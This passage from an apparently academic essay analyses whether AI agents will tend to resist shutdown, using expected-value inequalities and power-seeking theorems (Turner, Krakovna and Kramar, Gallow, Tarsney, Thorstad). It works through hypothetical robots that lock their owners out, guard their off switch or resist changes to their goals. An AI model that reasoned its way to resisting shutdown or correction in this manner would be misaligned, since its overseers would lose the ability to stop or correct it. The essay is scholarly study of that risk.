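In the first case, p − q is 0.65, and resisting triples the chance of coffee. In the second, p − q is −0.02. The robot would do better to accept the stop even if resisting had no other downside, and it would have a reason to press the switch itself if the owner hadn't thought of using the better robot. In the third, the owner is interfering to repair the robot, which has even more to gain from accepting. The robot's only goal in all three cases is coffee, but survival helps it reach that goal only in the first and hinders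 it in the other two.

The inequality assumes that the stop is certain to come unless the robot prevents it. If the robot thinks there is only a chance s that somebody will stop it, it gains by acting in advance only if

s(p − q) > c.

With the numbers in the first row, s has to be greater than 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. A robot that put the danger at 5% would leave the switch alone. The roboticist in Omohundro's fourth step, who will keep trying until he succeeds, is an extreme case, with s close to 1.

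Copies reduce the value of any one machine. If a hundred chess robots win equal numbers of games and each cares about the total, losing one reduces the total by only 1%. Omohundro accepts that this makes the loss less serious, but expects each robot to keep protecting itself because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'. That reason is weaker if the others are exact copies, though somebody might tamper with them later. Bostrom goes further and says that software agents able to duplicate themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. The robots would still have reason to resist an operator who wanted to shut down all hundred, since that would end the whole group's wins. Omohundro also expects machines to make copies as one way of protecting themselves.

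Even a small goal may keep giving the robot reasons to survive after the robot has achieved it. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it can raise the probability of success a little by counting again, and then again. He uses the example to explain why a modest goal might lead an agent to acquire unlimited resources, but it applies equally to staying switched on. Suppose the coffee robot is 99.90% sure that its owner has the coffee, and could become 99.95% sure by going back to look. Then p − q is 0.0005. That isn't worth a struggle that lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, but it is worth locking a door if doing so doesn't lower that chance at all and the robot cares about nothing else.

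### Goals that require the agent by definition

In all these cases, somebody has to estimate p and q. For some goals, however, the content of the goal settles the matter. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers goals whose attainment requires the agent to keep operating for some length of time with its objective unchanged. If the agent has to run until time T, and somebody stops it permanently before then, it can't reach the goal. So

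q = 0, and p − q = p,

which is positive if the agent had any chance to begin with. Clark says that the loss follows "by entailment". He does not need to survey other goals or assume anything about how common such goals are, and he presents this as an answer to critics who say that the case for convergence depends on an arbitrary way of picking goals at random.

The step is valid, but it covers fewer goals than it seems to. Clark excludes any goal that the agent could reach by delegating the work or by starting a process that then runs without it. He quotes Russell's line about fetching coffee in support, but his argument doesn't cover the goal that coffee arrives, because a colleague might bring it. The goal would have to be something like "I myself fetch the coffee". Clark also assumes that the agent sees no benefit in human intervention, so the argument doesn't cover a robot that expects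 its owner to mend a fault.

Clark concedes that his claim is "nearly analytic", meaning true almost by definition, once he has stated all its conditions. He also concedes that knowing the effect's direction but not its size is enough to identify an incentive but not to make a prediction. Like Gewirth, he relies on what a purpose requires, but his inference applies only to agents whose goals require them to keep operating. Joan, who wants only to be dead, is therefore not a counterexample.

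### From one goal to most goals

To reach the convergence claim, which is about most goals in most situations, somebody has to add a premise about how often p exceeds q by enough. Let μ be a way of weighting combinations of goal and situation so that the weights add up to 1. The premise is then

μ(combinations in which p − q > c) is well above ½.

Suppose a factory makes a hundred robots. Seventy are coffee robots that nobody could easily replace, twenty have a better robot ready to replace them, and ten have the goal of switching themselves off after one errand. In this batch, 70% gain by resisting shutdown. If the factory instead makes thirty of the first kind, sixty of the second and ten of the third, the figure falls to 30%, although every robot still does the same calculation. The single-goal claim is true of both batches, so it can't explain why the convergence claim is true of the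 first and false of the second.

Omohundro and Bostrom seem to weight goals differently. Omohundro counts the goals that people are likely to give machines, so he can set self-destructive ones aside. Bostrom often writes about the space of all possible minds, most of which nobody will ever build. Evidence from actual products bears directly only on Omohundro's weighting. For Bostrom's, researchers have turned to theorems about goals drawn from a specified set.

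Omohundro supports his generalisation with the premise that most goals require physical and computational resources. This premise is plausible, but it supports acquiring resources better than it supports surviving. Making coffee requires water, power and somebody to carry the cup, but a second robot can use the water and power just as well as the first. For p to exceed q, the goal must be impossible, or at least hard, to reach without this particular agent.

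That is more likely for some goals than for others. If the goal of Bostrom's machine is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and somebody switches it off, probably nobody else will take over the counting, so q is close to zero. If its goal is to find a cure for a disease, thousands of people will carry on looking for one. Survival therefore tends to be most useful to agents whose goals nobody else shares, and a machine that shared its operators' goals would often have less to lose by letting them replace it. It would still have a reason to resist if it thought they were about to replace it with something worse.

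One argument for the missing premise relies on the wrong conditional probability. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) warns that the argument from usefulness does not mean that every AI system will protect itself. But he also explains why survival is useful by saying that in nearly all scenarios where a goal is achieved, the system is still working when that happens. This concerns the probability that the system is running given that the goal is achieved, whereas the argument needs the probability that the goal is achieved given that the system is running. Suppose an office robot runs on 99 days out of 100, and coffee arrives on 95% of days whether or not the robot is running. The robot would be running on 99% of the days when coffee arrives, even though it makes no difference to whether the coffee arrives.

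### Agents with several goals

Even if survival helps with most goals, it might not help most agents, because an agent can have many goals at once. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many of the arguments that AI threatens human existence, makes this objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He breaks the usual argument into three steps: survival raises the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue survival, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. He objects to the move from the first step to the second because an agent may care about both coffee and respecting people's wishes, and what helps with one may hinder the other.

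In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He uses this example to challenge the step in Bostrom's thesis from what would help agents to what they will pursue.

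We can use the inequality to see how strong the objection is. Suppose the coffee robot also values its owner's ability to switch it off as much as w cups of coffee. With the numbers from the first row of the table, resisting is worth 0.90 cups and accepting is worth 0.30 + w cups. The robot resists only if w is less than 0.60, so even a fairly weak concern for the owner's control is enough to stop it from resisting.

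But suppose the same robot is carrying medicine it values as much as a hundred cups of coffee, with the probabilities unchanged. Resisting is now worth 90 and accepting is worth 30 + w, so w has to reach 60. A concern for the owner that easily outweighed the coffee would not change the robot's choice here. A designer could avoid this by giving the robot a rule that no amount of medicine can outweigh, but then the robot would no longer be weighing its goals against each other.

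Thorstad recognises this possibility and calls an extreme form of it "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that the success it could achieve outweighs the disempowerment of humanity. He asks why anyone should expect people to build and deploy such agents. The standard answer is that designers may specify goals badly, or that a machine may learn the wrong goal in training. He replies that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal of morality. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise competing values, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how much weight the model would give those values when acting on a task.

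Extra goals can also strengthen the case for survival. A robot that fetches coffee, waters the plants and looks after an elderly neighbour has three reasons to stay switched on. If it cared deeply about the neighbour, it might resist shutdown harder than a robot that cared only about coffee. Only certain goals, such as respect for the owner's decisions, count against resistance. So having several goals doesn't by itself favour either side, and Thorstad is right that the argument needs assumptions about which goals agents have and how they weigh them.

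He also objects to using the argument to predict a catastrophe. That prediction requires agents that would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to human extinction, but extinction would make a great many goals unachievable. A coffee robot has nobody to serve if everyone is dead, so if it knew that it was about to cause extinction, p would fall towards zero and so would its reason to keep running. The machine on Boracay could still go on counting, so the objection doesn't apply to machines that are indifferent to people, which are the ones that originally worried Bostrom.

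Omohundro could accept most of this, since a strong concern for people's wishes would be one way to counteract the drives. But he thinks machines will protect themselves unless designers take great care, whereas Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this, and that ordinary training may already supply many of the competing values. Reasoning about a chess robot can't settle who is right, because the robot has only one goal.

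### Whether a goal gives a reason for whatever promotes it

Bostrom argues from what would make an agent more likely to succeed to what it has an instrumental reason to do. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this step requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. On fit-based accounts, the action has to fit the goal in some appropriate way. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the dangerous forms of convergence.

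On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than an alternative would, so the verdict can change with the alternative used for comparison. Suppose the coffee robot has a 90% chance of getting coffee if it locks the owner out, a 30% chance if the owner switches it off, and a 95% chance if nobody bothers it. Locking the door promotes the goal compared with being switched off, but not compared with being left alone. If the robot could also ask the owner to wait ten minutes, with a 93% chance of coffee, it would have no good reason to lock the door, even though locking it would still be better than being switched off.

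A defender of convergence can avoid choosing a baseline by comparing all the options with one another. Omohundro's robot does this when it calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the action with the highest. To predict the robot's behaviour, we need only assume that it chooses this way. We don't have to decide whether the chosen action "promotes" chess, or whether the robot has a reason to perform it in any deeper sense.

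This reply seems good enough for the single-goal claim, but the defender now has to show, for a wide range of goals, that protecting the off switch is better than every alternative, including polite requests and finishing early. That is much harder than showing that survival makes success more likely than destruction would. The reply also relies again on Omohundro's assumption that capable machines will behave like maximisers, which Bostrom's version did not need.

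### Whether an agent has to keep its present goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both hold that agents will protect their goals as well as themselves. Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist anyone who tries to make it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers protecting goals even more fundamental than survival. An agent that survives but loses its goal will no longer work towards it, while a copy with the same goal can continue after the original is gone.

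The two aims can conflict. Omohundro thinks that a machine facing destruction may agree to a change of goals, as a criminal might accept rehabilitation to avoid prison. Say the chess robot would play a hundred games a year with its current goals, sixty after the change and none if unplugged. It would resist the change if it could, but prefer it to being unplugged, because sixty games are better than none by its current standards.

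Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose that on Tuesday the chess robot gives up its goal of winning games. On Monday it wanted to win and did what winning required. On Wednesday it does nothing to win, but it no longer wants to. There seems to be no day on which it has the goal and fails to take the necessary means. On their view, an agent doesn't fail at means-ends reasoning by changing its ends.

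Beyleveld's version of the instrumental principle points the same way, since an agent that gives up a purpose has complied with it.

The obvious reply is that, while the robot still aims to win at chess, it can foresee that accepting the change will lead to fewer wins. If it chooses to accept the change, it is choosing badly by its own standards at that moment, just as it would be if it threw away its chess books. This reply is strong when a robot deliberately edits its own utility function. It is weaker when a goal simply fades, as many human goals do, because the agent then makes no choice that could be judged by the old goal.

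Some people also have moral reasons to keep their goals. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of its authors accepts that someone who believes it is wrong to bring about an outcome may have a reason to avoid becoming a person who would do so. But the author adds that defenders of convergence can't rely on this, because their thesis is supposed to hold whether or not there are moral facts.

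The timing problem concerns goals and doesn't transfer directly to survival. When the owner reaches for the switch, the coffee robot still wants the coffee to arrive. If it lets the owner switch it off when it could easily keep running, and the chance of coffee is then only 30%, it neglects a means to a goal it has at that moment. It could avoid this by dropping the goal first. If Southan and colleagues are right, means-ends reasoning doesn't forbid that, so even a perfectly rational robot might stop wanting coffee as soon as its owner wanted it off. But a robot that judges every option by its present utility function, including the option of changing that function, would not choose to drop the goal unless somebody had designed it to.

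For software agents, the objection may bear more directly on survival. Bostrom suggests that if such agents can copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds, keeping the same goals might become a key part of what it means for them to survive. An agent like this with no reason to keep its goals would then have lost much of its reason to survive, even if its hardware kept running.

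## Mathematical results on how many goals favour survival

The argument from usefulness still needs a premise about how often survival is worth what the agent must give up for it. Several researchers have tried to prove one. They define a small artificial world, vary the agent's goal, and count the goals for which surviving is the best choice. In one simple case, surviving is best for three goals in four. J. Dmitri Gallow, who also considers goals picked at random, finds no better than even odds that surviving is best. Both results can be right, because they rest on different assumptions about what the agent can bring about and what it might care about.

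### States, actions and rewards

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, a simplified world that an agent moves through one step at a time. At each step, the world is in one of a fixed number of states, such as "robot in the hall", and the agent chooses an action. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later states count. At 0, only the next state counts, and close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Since the reward function represents the goal, counting goals means counting reward functions.

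Researchers usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and whose reward it receives forever. That reward only measures how desirable it is, under the agent's goal, for the machine to stay off. If a designer wanted a robot to stop for good after one errand, shutdown could have the highest reward of any state.

### Three goals in four

Suppose the coffee robot is standing in the hall. One action switches it off permanently. The other takes it through a door, after which it can settle for good in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. The robot is so patient that only its final state matters. We draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, and then reason as follows:

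1. Because the distribution is continuous, the chance of a tie is zero, so exactly one end state has the highest reward.
2. Because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, with probability 1/4.
3. Switching off is optimal only if "off" is the best of the four.
4. Carrying on is therefore optimal with probability 3/4.

With k end states behind the door, the same reasoning gives

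P(carrying on is optimal) = k/(k + 1).

This is 1/2 for one room, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, but the robot's patience does. Suppose the space just behind the door has a reward of its own, and all the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A robot with γ = 0 compares only that space with being off, so its odds are even. For other values of γ, the probability that carrying on is optimal is

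(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4,

where 1/2 is the average reward behind the door and 3/4 is the average of the best of three rooms. A robot with γ = 0.5 would carry on for 62.5% of goals.

### What "most" counts

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result that doesn't depend on random draws. They consider every way of rearranging any reward function's numbers among the states. If the robot's goal gives the four end states rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. "Off" gets the 3 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote with one vote per arrangement, which carrying on wins here by 18 to 6.

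"Most reward functions" is shorthand for the result of such votes. It means that, whichever reward function one starts from,

arrangements that favour carrying on ≥ arrangements that favour shutdown.

The inequality follows from a symmetry. Each goal that favours shutdown can be paired with one that favours carrying on by swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen", because the robot can reach the kitchen only by carrying on. Goals that give the garden or the garage the highest reward also favour carrying on, but this pairing doesn't match them with any goal that favours shutdown, so more goals favour carrying on.

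For an agent with any given level of patience, the match has to cover everything the agent might do along the way, and few environments meet this condition. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, only the places or cycles where it could stay indefinitely have to match. Turner and colleagues apply this second condition to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is on the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going elsewhere can lead to thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

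Turner and colleagues describe this as seeking power. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could expect from then on, averaged over many possible goals. A state with more options usually has more power. But they also give an example in which gaining power would be a detour for most goals, so most goals don't always favour the state with more power.

The vote counts every arrangement of rewards equally, however likely anyone is to build a robot with it. An owner who wants coffee would give the kitchen the highest reward. Hardly anybody would order a robot that favours sitting in the garage, but that arrangement also gets one vote. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others. Their vote therefore proves the convergence claim only for someone willing to weight all the arrangements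 equally.

### Agents that do not choose the best option

Real machines seldom act optimally or know everything about their surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function used in training. They call a rule retargetable if every setting that leads to outcome A can be rearranged into one that leads to outcome B. If each setting that leads to A has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the robot's hall, n is 3, which gives 3/4 again.

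The decision rule doesn't have to be clever. Turner and Tadepalli include one that picks an end state at random, one that reads a number from one to six and runs into the ghost only on a one, and one that chooses whatever is worst by its own standards. In the hall, a robot following this last rule switches itself off only if "off" has the lowest reward, so it also stays on for three goals out of four.

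Survival does nothing for the perverse robot's goal, so the 3 to 1 ratio can't be a measure of usefulness alone. The ratio is 3 to 1 because there are three rooms and one way of being off. For an optimal robot, it also happens to be the ratio of goals that survival serves to goals that it doesn't.

Some rules are not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" rule that picks the same outcome at every setting, and they accept that their results don't apply to it. A robot that always switched off when asked, whatever other goals its designers had given it, would be stubborn in this way.

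The results also depend on what is rewarded. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five opening moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that climbing down is the only way to stay alive. If the opening moves themselves are rewarded, most ways of assigning the rewards favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If the rewards are for situations the player could reach later, most ways of assigning them favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind of reward more useful in practice, since people usually train machines to achieve results.

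Turner and Tadepalli also expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, could not get out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another room. Go-Explore, a later system, explores well enough to be sent almost anywhere. They therefore speculate that advanced training will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power. But they point out that a trained network need not pursue the reward its engineers used.

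### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains the goals consistent with the training rewards. They prove that in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad explains how the proof works. Suppose engineers train the coffee robot in an office where nobody ever switches it off, then send it to a new building where one of its options is to shut down permanently.

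1. Training determines how the robot behaves in the old office. It leaves open what rewards the robot gives to states it has never visited.
2. Take any goal that fits the training and favours shutdown in the new building. Exchange the reward for being off with the reward for some state the robot could keep returning to, such as standing in the lobby.
3. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state occurred there. If the robot is patient enough, the new goal makes shutting down a mistake.
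4. With n states like the lobby, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. If the robot is equally likely to have learned any of them, the chance that it accepts shutdown is about 1 in n + 1.

Thorstad rejects the assumption in the last step that all these goals are equally likely. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake and could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. If these options were equally likely, every extra way of misbehaving would make walking away less likely. But someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone too, however many other things they could do with it. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

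Suppose there is a 90% chance that the robot has learned to stop when asked and applies this everywhere, and that otherwise all the goals are equally likely. With ninety-nine places like the lobby, it accepts shutdown with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or just over 90%. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, the probability would be 1%. The number of places the robot could stand has little effect on the result when its training is likely to carry over.

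The theorem cannot show how well training carries over in actual systems, but it does give a reason to worry about agents that have never experienced shutdown. If training had included being off, the reward for that state would be fixed, and the exchange in the second step might not be possible. Thorstad agrees that giving systems plenty of experience with shutdown requests could be worthwhile.

### Why Gallow finds even odds

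In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to make some kinds of choice than others. Clark reports two of these biases, one towards keeping its present desires and the other towards "choices which afford more choices later on". But Gallow finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to act to promote its own survival.

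An agent with random desires may care about anything, including what happens after it is gone. Suppose a household robot can switch off or stay on, that each choice leads to a different future for the house and its occupants, and that the robot has no further influence on either future. If we draw the value of each future independently from the same distribution, the robot is equally likely to prefer either one. Its survival in one of them doesn't change this, because random desires are as likely to count against survival as to favour it.

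For the robot in the hall, more than half of possible goals favour staying on only because it can then choose the best of three rooms. Without that choice, the share falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The extra quarter is an instance of the bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later. That bias favours survival only if survival brings further choices and those choices affect a large part of what the agent cares about.

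Any surviving agent presumably has further choices, but they may not matter much to it. Suppose the robot's choice of room determines a share λ of how good its future is, and things outside its control determine the rest. If we draw all the values uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the robot prefers to stay on with probability 1/2 + λ/4. For a household robot whose random desires mostly concern the weather, the neighbours and the next century, λ might be 0.1, which would make the probability 52.5%.

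The worked case also compares certain survival with certain shutdown, whereas many acts that promote survival only make it somewhat more likely. Suppose the robot is sure to survive if it guards its switch and has a 90% chance of surviving if it doesn't. If it survives, it chooses among three end states either way, but it values the same end state differently depending on whether it guarded the switch. If all the values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, guarding is the better choice about 56% of the time. Thorstad similarly notes, in discussing Gallow's work, that a bias towards preserving options isn't a bias towards maximising the chance that they remain.

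The answer changes again if a surviving agent can bring about the same outcome as shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that, with some idealisation, it can. A destroyed agent has no further effect on the world, and a surviving agent could also have none by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. In the hall, the robot would prefer to stay on whenever one of the rooms was best, and would be indifferent when "off" was best, because it could get the same result by standing idle. If it tosses a coin when indifferent, it stays on with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

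Thorstad shows that a different description can also reverse the result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same kind of count that favoured avoiding shutdown, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If the robot in the hall could choose among nine such states instead of being off, one of them would be the best end state nine times in twelve.

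| What the robot can bring about | Chance that a randomly drawn goal leads it to stay out of shutdown or Dreamland |
|---|---|
| One future if it switches off, a different one if it stays on, and no later choice | 1/2 |
| "Off", or its choice of three rooms | 3/4 |
| "Off", or its choice of three rooms and an idle state that counts as the same outcome as "off" | 7/8 |
| Its choice of nine Dreamland states, or its choice of three rooms | 1/4 |

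Thorstad is sympathetic to the obvious objection that a sensible agent would value Dreamland's nine states about equally, since one way of counting sheep is much like another, but points out that this abandons the method of counting states. If the nine states count as one, we also have to ask whether the kitchen, the garden and the garage count as three. For a robot that cares only about coffee, the garden and the garage may be the same outcome, because it gets no coffee in either. So which states count as different depends on the goal, but the method was supposed to work without knowing the goal.

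### When the counts predict behaviour

Tarsney looks for a version of the convergence claim that avoids these difficulties. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent that can guarantee coffee, guarantee tea or toss a coin between them has more power than one that can only toss the coin.

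He calls an agent random if its utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers every lottery the alternative does and others too. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

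These results need one option to be strictly better than the other in this sense, and Tarsney admits that real choices rarely look like that. Most actions close off some possibilities while keeping others open. He also proves that no complete ranking by power, or by anything else, could predict the choices of every random agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent may either

- rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or
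- raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

An agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule one out or make one more likely. If it is easy to please, and finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0), it gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the terrible outcome and 5/6 by making a perfect one more likely. If it is hard to please, and finds one outcome perfect and three terrible, it gets 1/3 by ruling out a terrible outcome and 1/2 by making the perfect one more likely. Neither option gives more power in a sense that both types of agent would recognise, so predicting a random agent's choice requires knowing which type is more common.

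Resisting shutdown has costs too, and the vote in the hall ignores them. Let the rewards again fall evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that getting past the owner to the door costs the robot a fixed amount c:

| Cost c | Chance that carrying on is still optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 45% |

A penalty for surviving of less than a third of the range of possible rewards is enough to turn a majority of goals favouring survival into a minority.

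Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that power could get whatever it wanted, so most agents would give up a great deal to have it. He thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do in a world where many powerful agents limit one another, and where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive lives. A robot deciding whether to dodge its owner in the hall is clearly in this more constrained situation.

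An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the agent's desires, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power. This seems right for agents picked at random, but if engineers have trained an agent to accept correction, we have a reason to expect the dislike.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues take their results as a warning about real machines. They write that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically possible, and they conjecture that very patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their proofs don't cover this conjecture, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

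Thorstad thinks that arguments about existential risk need a much stronger claim than the theorems support. They need to show that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some instrumental goal far enough to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Avoiding shutdown would not by itself do that. If an AI were already trying to disempower people, its ability to avoid shutdown would matter a great deal, because it would explain why they couldn't switch it off, but the AI would need some other reason to try to disempower them.

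Power, as these researchers define it, does not provide that reason by itself. Thorstad argues that an agent can want power so that it is in the best possible position to help people or save whales. Tarsney makes a similar point with friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings just by suggesting some. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes something to fight over when agents want different things and won't give way, so the argument for catastrophe also needs a premise about conflict between the agent's goals and ours.

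Thorstad's deepest objection is to drawing conclusions about an agent from rearrangements of its values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, the same person would rob her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most arrangements of the values would favour some crime. We can infer almost nothing from this about what the person will do, or even about how easily they could have turned out differently, because they did not acquire their values at random from their upbringing. Likewise, an AI that prefers shutdown to disempowering people did not necessarily get that preference by luck.

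This objection is convincing against treating the vote as a forecast about trained machines, but less so against Tarsney's use of it as a starting point when we know nothing about an agent's goals. The disagreement is then about how much we know. Thorstad relies on evidence that current systems understand a good deal of morality, while Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random. People can also worry about shutdown without claiming that most goals favour survival. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

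### The goals that favour shutdown

These theorems count against the structural claim, whatever they show about the convergence claim. In six of the 24 arrangements of rewards in the hall, switching off is the optimal choice. A robot with one of those goals goes straight to the switch, which is not a mistake by its own standards or the theory's. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on such goals, because it pairs each goal that favours shutdown with one that doesn't. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proved a related theorem, likewise finds that agents will press the button themselves if they prefer what would follow from shutdown.

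Like Joan, who wants only to be dead, the robot has to keep going until it reaches the switch, but its reward function need not reward that last step.

Tarsney's theorem about options that extend the range of lotteries in every direction comes closest to the claim that self-preservation follows from having goals at all. It covers every agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney thinks survival will typically be an option of this kind, which would give nearly all such agents at least some reason to survive. But his view of survival rests on the assumption that a surviving agent could match the effects of its own destruction by doing nothing.

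An agent that wants to be off can't get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing. If the outcomes record whether the agent is running, permanent shutdown makes it certain that the agent is off. A lottery that makes something certain lies on the edge of the range of possible lotteries, and no agent can go beyond that edge. Tarsney's theorem then doesn't apply, and Joan's preference for being dead is as consistent as any other. If the outcomes don't record whether the agent is running, the theorem may apply, but only because no agent in the model can want to be off.

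## Agents that pursue goals and accept their own end

An agent can pursue an ordinary goal, such as taking measurements or bringing coffee, and still accept its own end. Some agents of this kind are easy to imagine, and others are formal designs by AI researchers and philosophers who want machines that people can reliably switch off. A defender of the structural claim may find these agents harder to dismiss as a trick of the mathematics than a robot that heads for its own off switch because it likes being off best.

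### Four agents that care only about their task

Imagine four agents, each of which cares about its task and nothing else:

- A space probe has to measure the gases deep in a planet's atmosphere. It can do this only by diving in, and the dive will destroy it.
- A coffee robot has delivered the coffee, knows that it has, and has no other errands.
- A robot librarian is cataloguing an archive when its owners offer to replace it with a better machine that has the same goal.
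- A translation program is one of two hundred identical copies working through a manuscript. The operators want to stop one copy, and the others would take over its pages.

An agent gains by resisting its end only if p − q > c, where p is its chance of success if it keeps running, q is its chance if it doesn't, and c is what it loses by resisting. In the table, c is set to 0.05. For the probe, "keeps running" means staying in orbit instead of diving.

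| Agent | p | q | Structural claim | Single-goal claim | Convergence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe about to dive | 0 | 0.90 | It must value surviving the dive | Does not apply, because the goal requires the probe's destruction | An exception, which "most goals" allows |
| Robot that has delivered the coffee | 1 | 1 | It must value staying on | No longer applies, because nothing is left to achieve | An exception once the task is over |
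| Librarian with a better successor | 0.80 | 0.95 | It must value its own survival, even if it values the catalogue more | Does not apply, because success is more likely without this agent | An exception, which "most situations" allows |
| One translator among two hundred | 0.990 | 0.985 | Each copy must value its own survival | Applies, but the gain of 0.005 is smaller than c | Copies will tend to protect the group, not every member |

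None of the four gains by resisting. Only the structural claim implies that they are making a mistake, since it requires them to value their survival whatever p and q are. If any of them is coherent, the structural claim is false.

The probe has a reason to survive during the flight out. Suppose the flight takes seven years. If a fault shut the probe down in the third year, it would never take its measurements, so at that point q is 0 and p − q is 0.90. The probe will therefore steer round debris and save power. Somebody who watched it for those seven years might conclude that it wanted to live, although it will dive when the flight ends.

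The librarian's willingness to step aside depends on trust. Let t be the probability, by its own estimate, that the new machine really has the same goal, and suppose that a machine with any other goal would catalogue nothing. Then q is 0.95t, and the librarian gains by resisting if

0.80 − 0.95t > 0.05,

which is true when t is below about 0.79. An agent that would happily give way to a better successor may therefore still fight one that it has never heard of.

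The librarian and the translator have ordinary goals, but their situations make survival unimportant. The convergence claim is about most situations as well as most goals, and operators can influence which situations are common. If a company always had a better successor ready and let its machines check this, the claim would be less true of those machines, even though their goals would be the same.

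### Whether the four are really agents

A defender of the structural claim could reply that the probe is not an agent. Gewirth's agents act voluntarily for purposes of their own, whereas a probe runs a program that engineers wrote. This is reasonable if the probe fires its engines on a timer. But a probe could also choose its own route, drop an experiment when an instrument fails, and look for the entry point that would give the best readings. If that probe still isn't an agent because it lacks consciousness or free choice, the defender has to explain why a conscious probe that chose freely couldn't have the same goal, since a human pilot who volunteered for a one-way mission apparently could.

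The defender might instead deny that the probe is an agent because it does not value surviving the dive. The structural claim would then be true only because the defender had defined agents as things that value their survival. The claim would not help a machine's owner find out whether the machine was such an agent.

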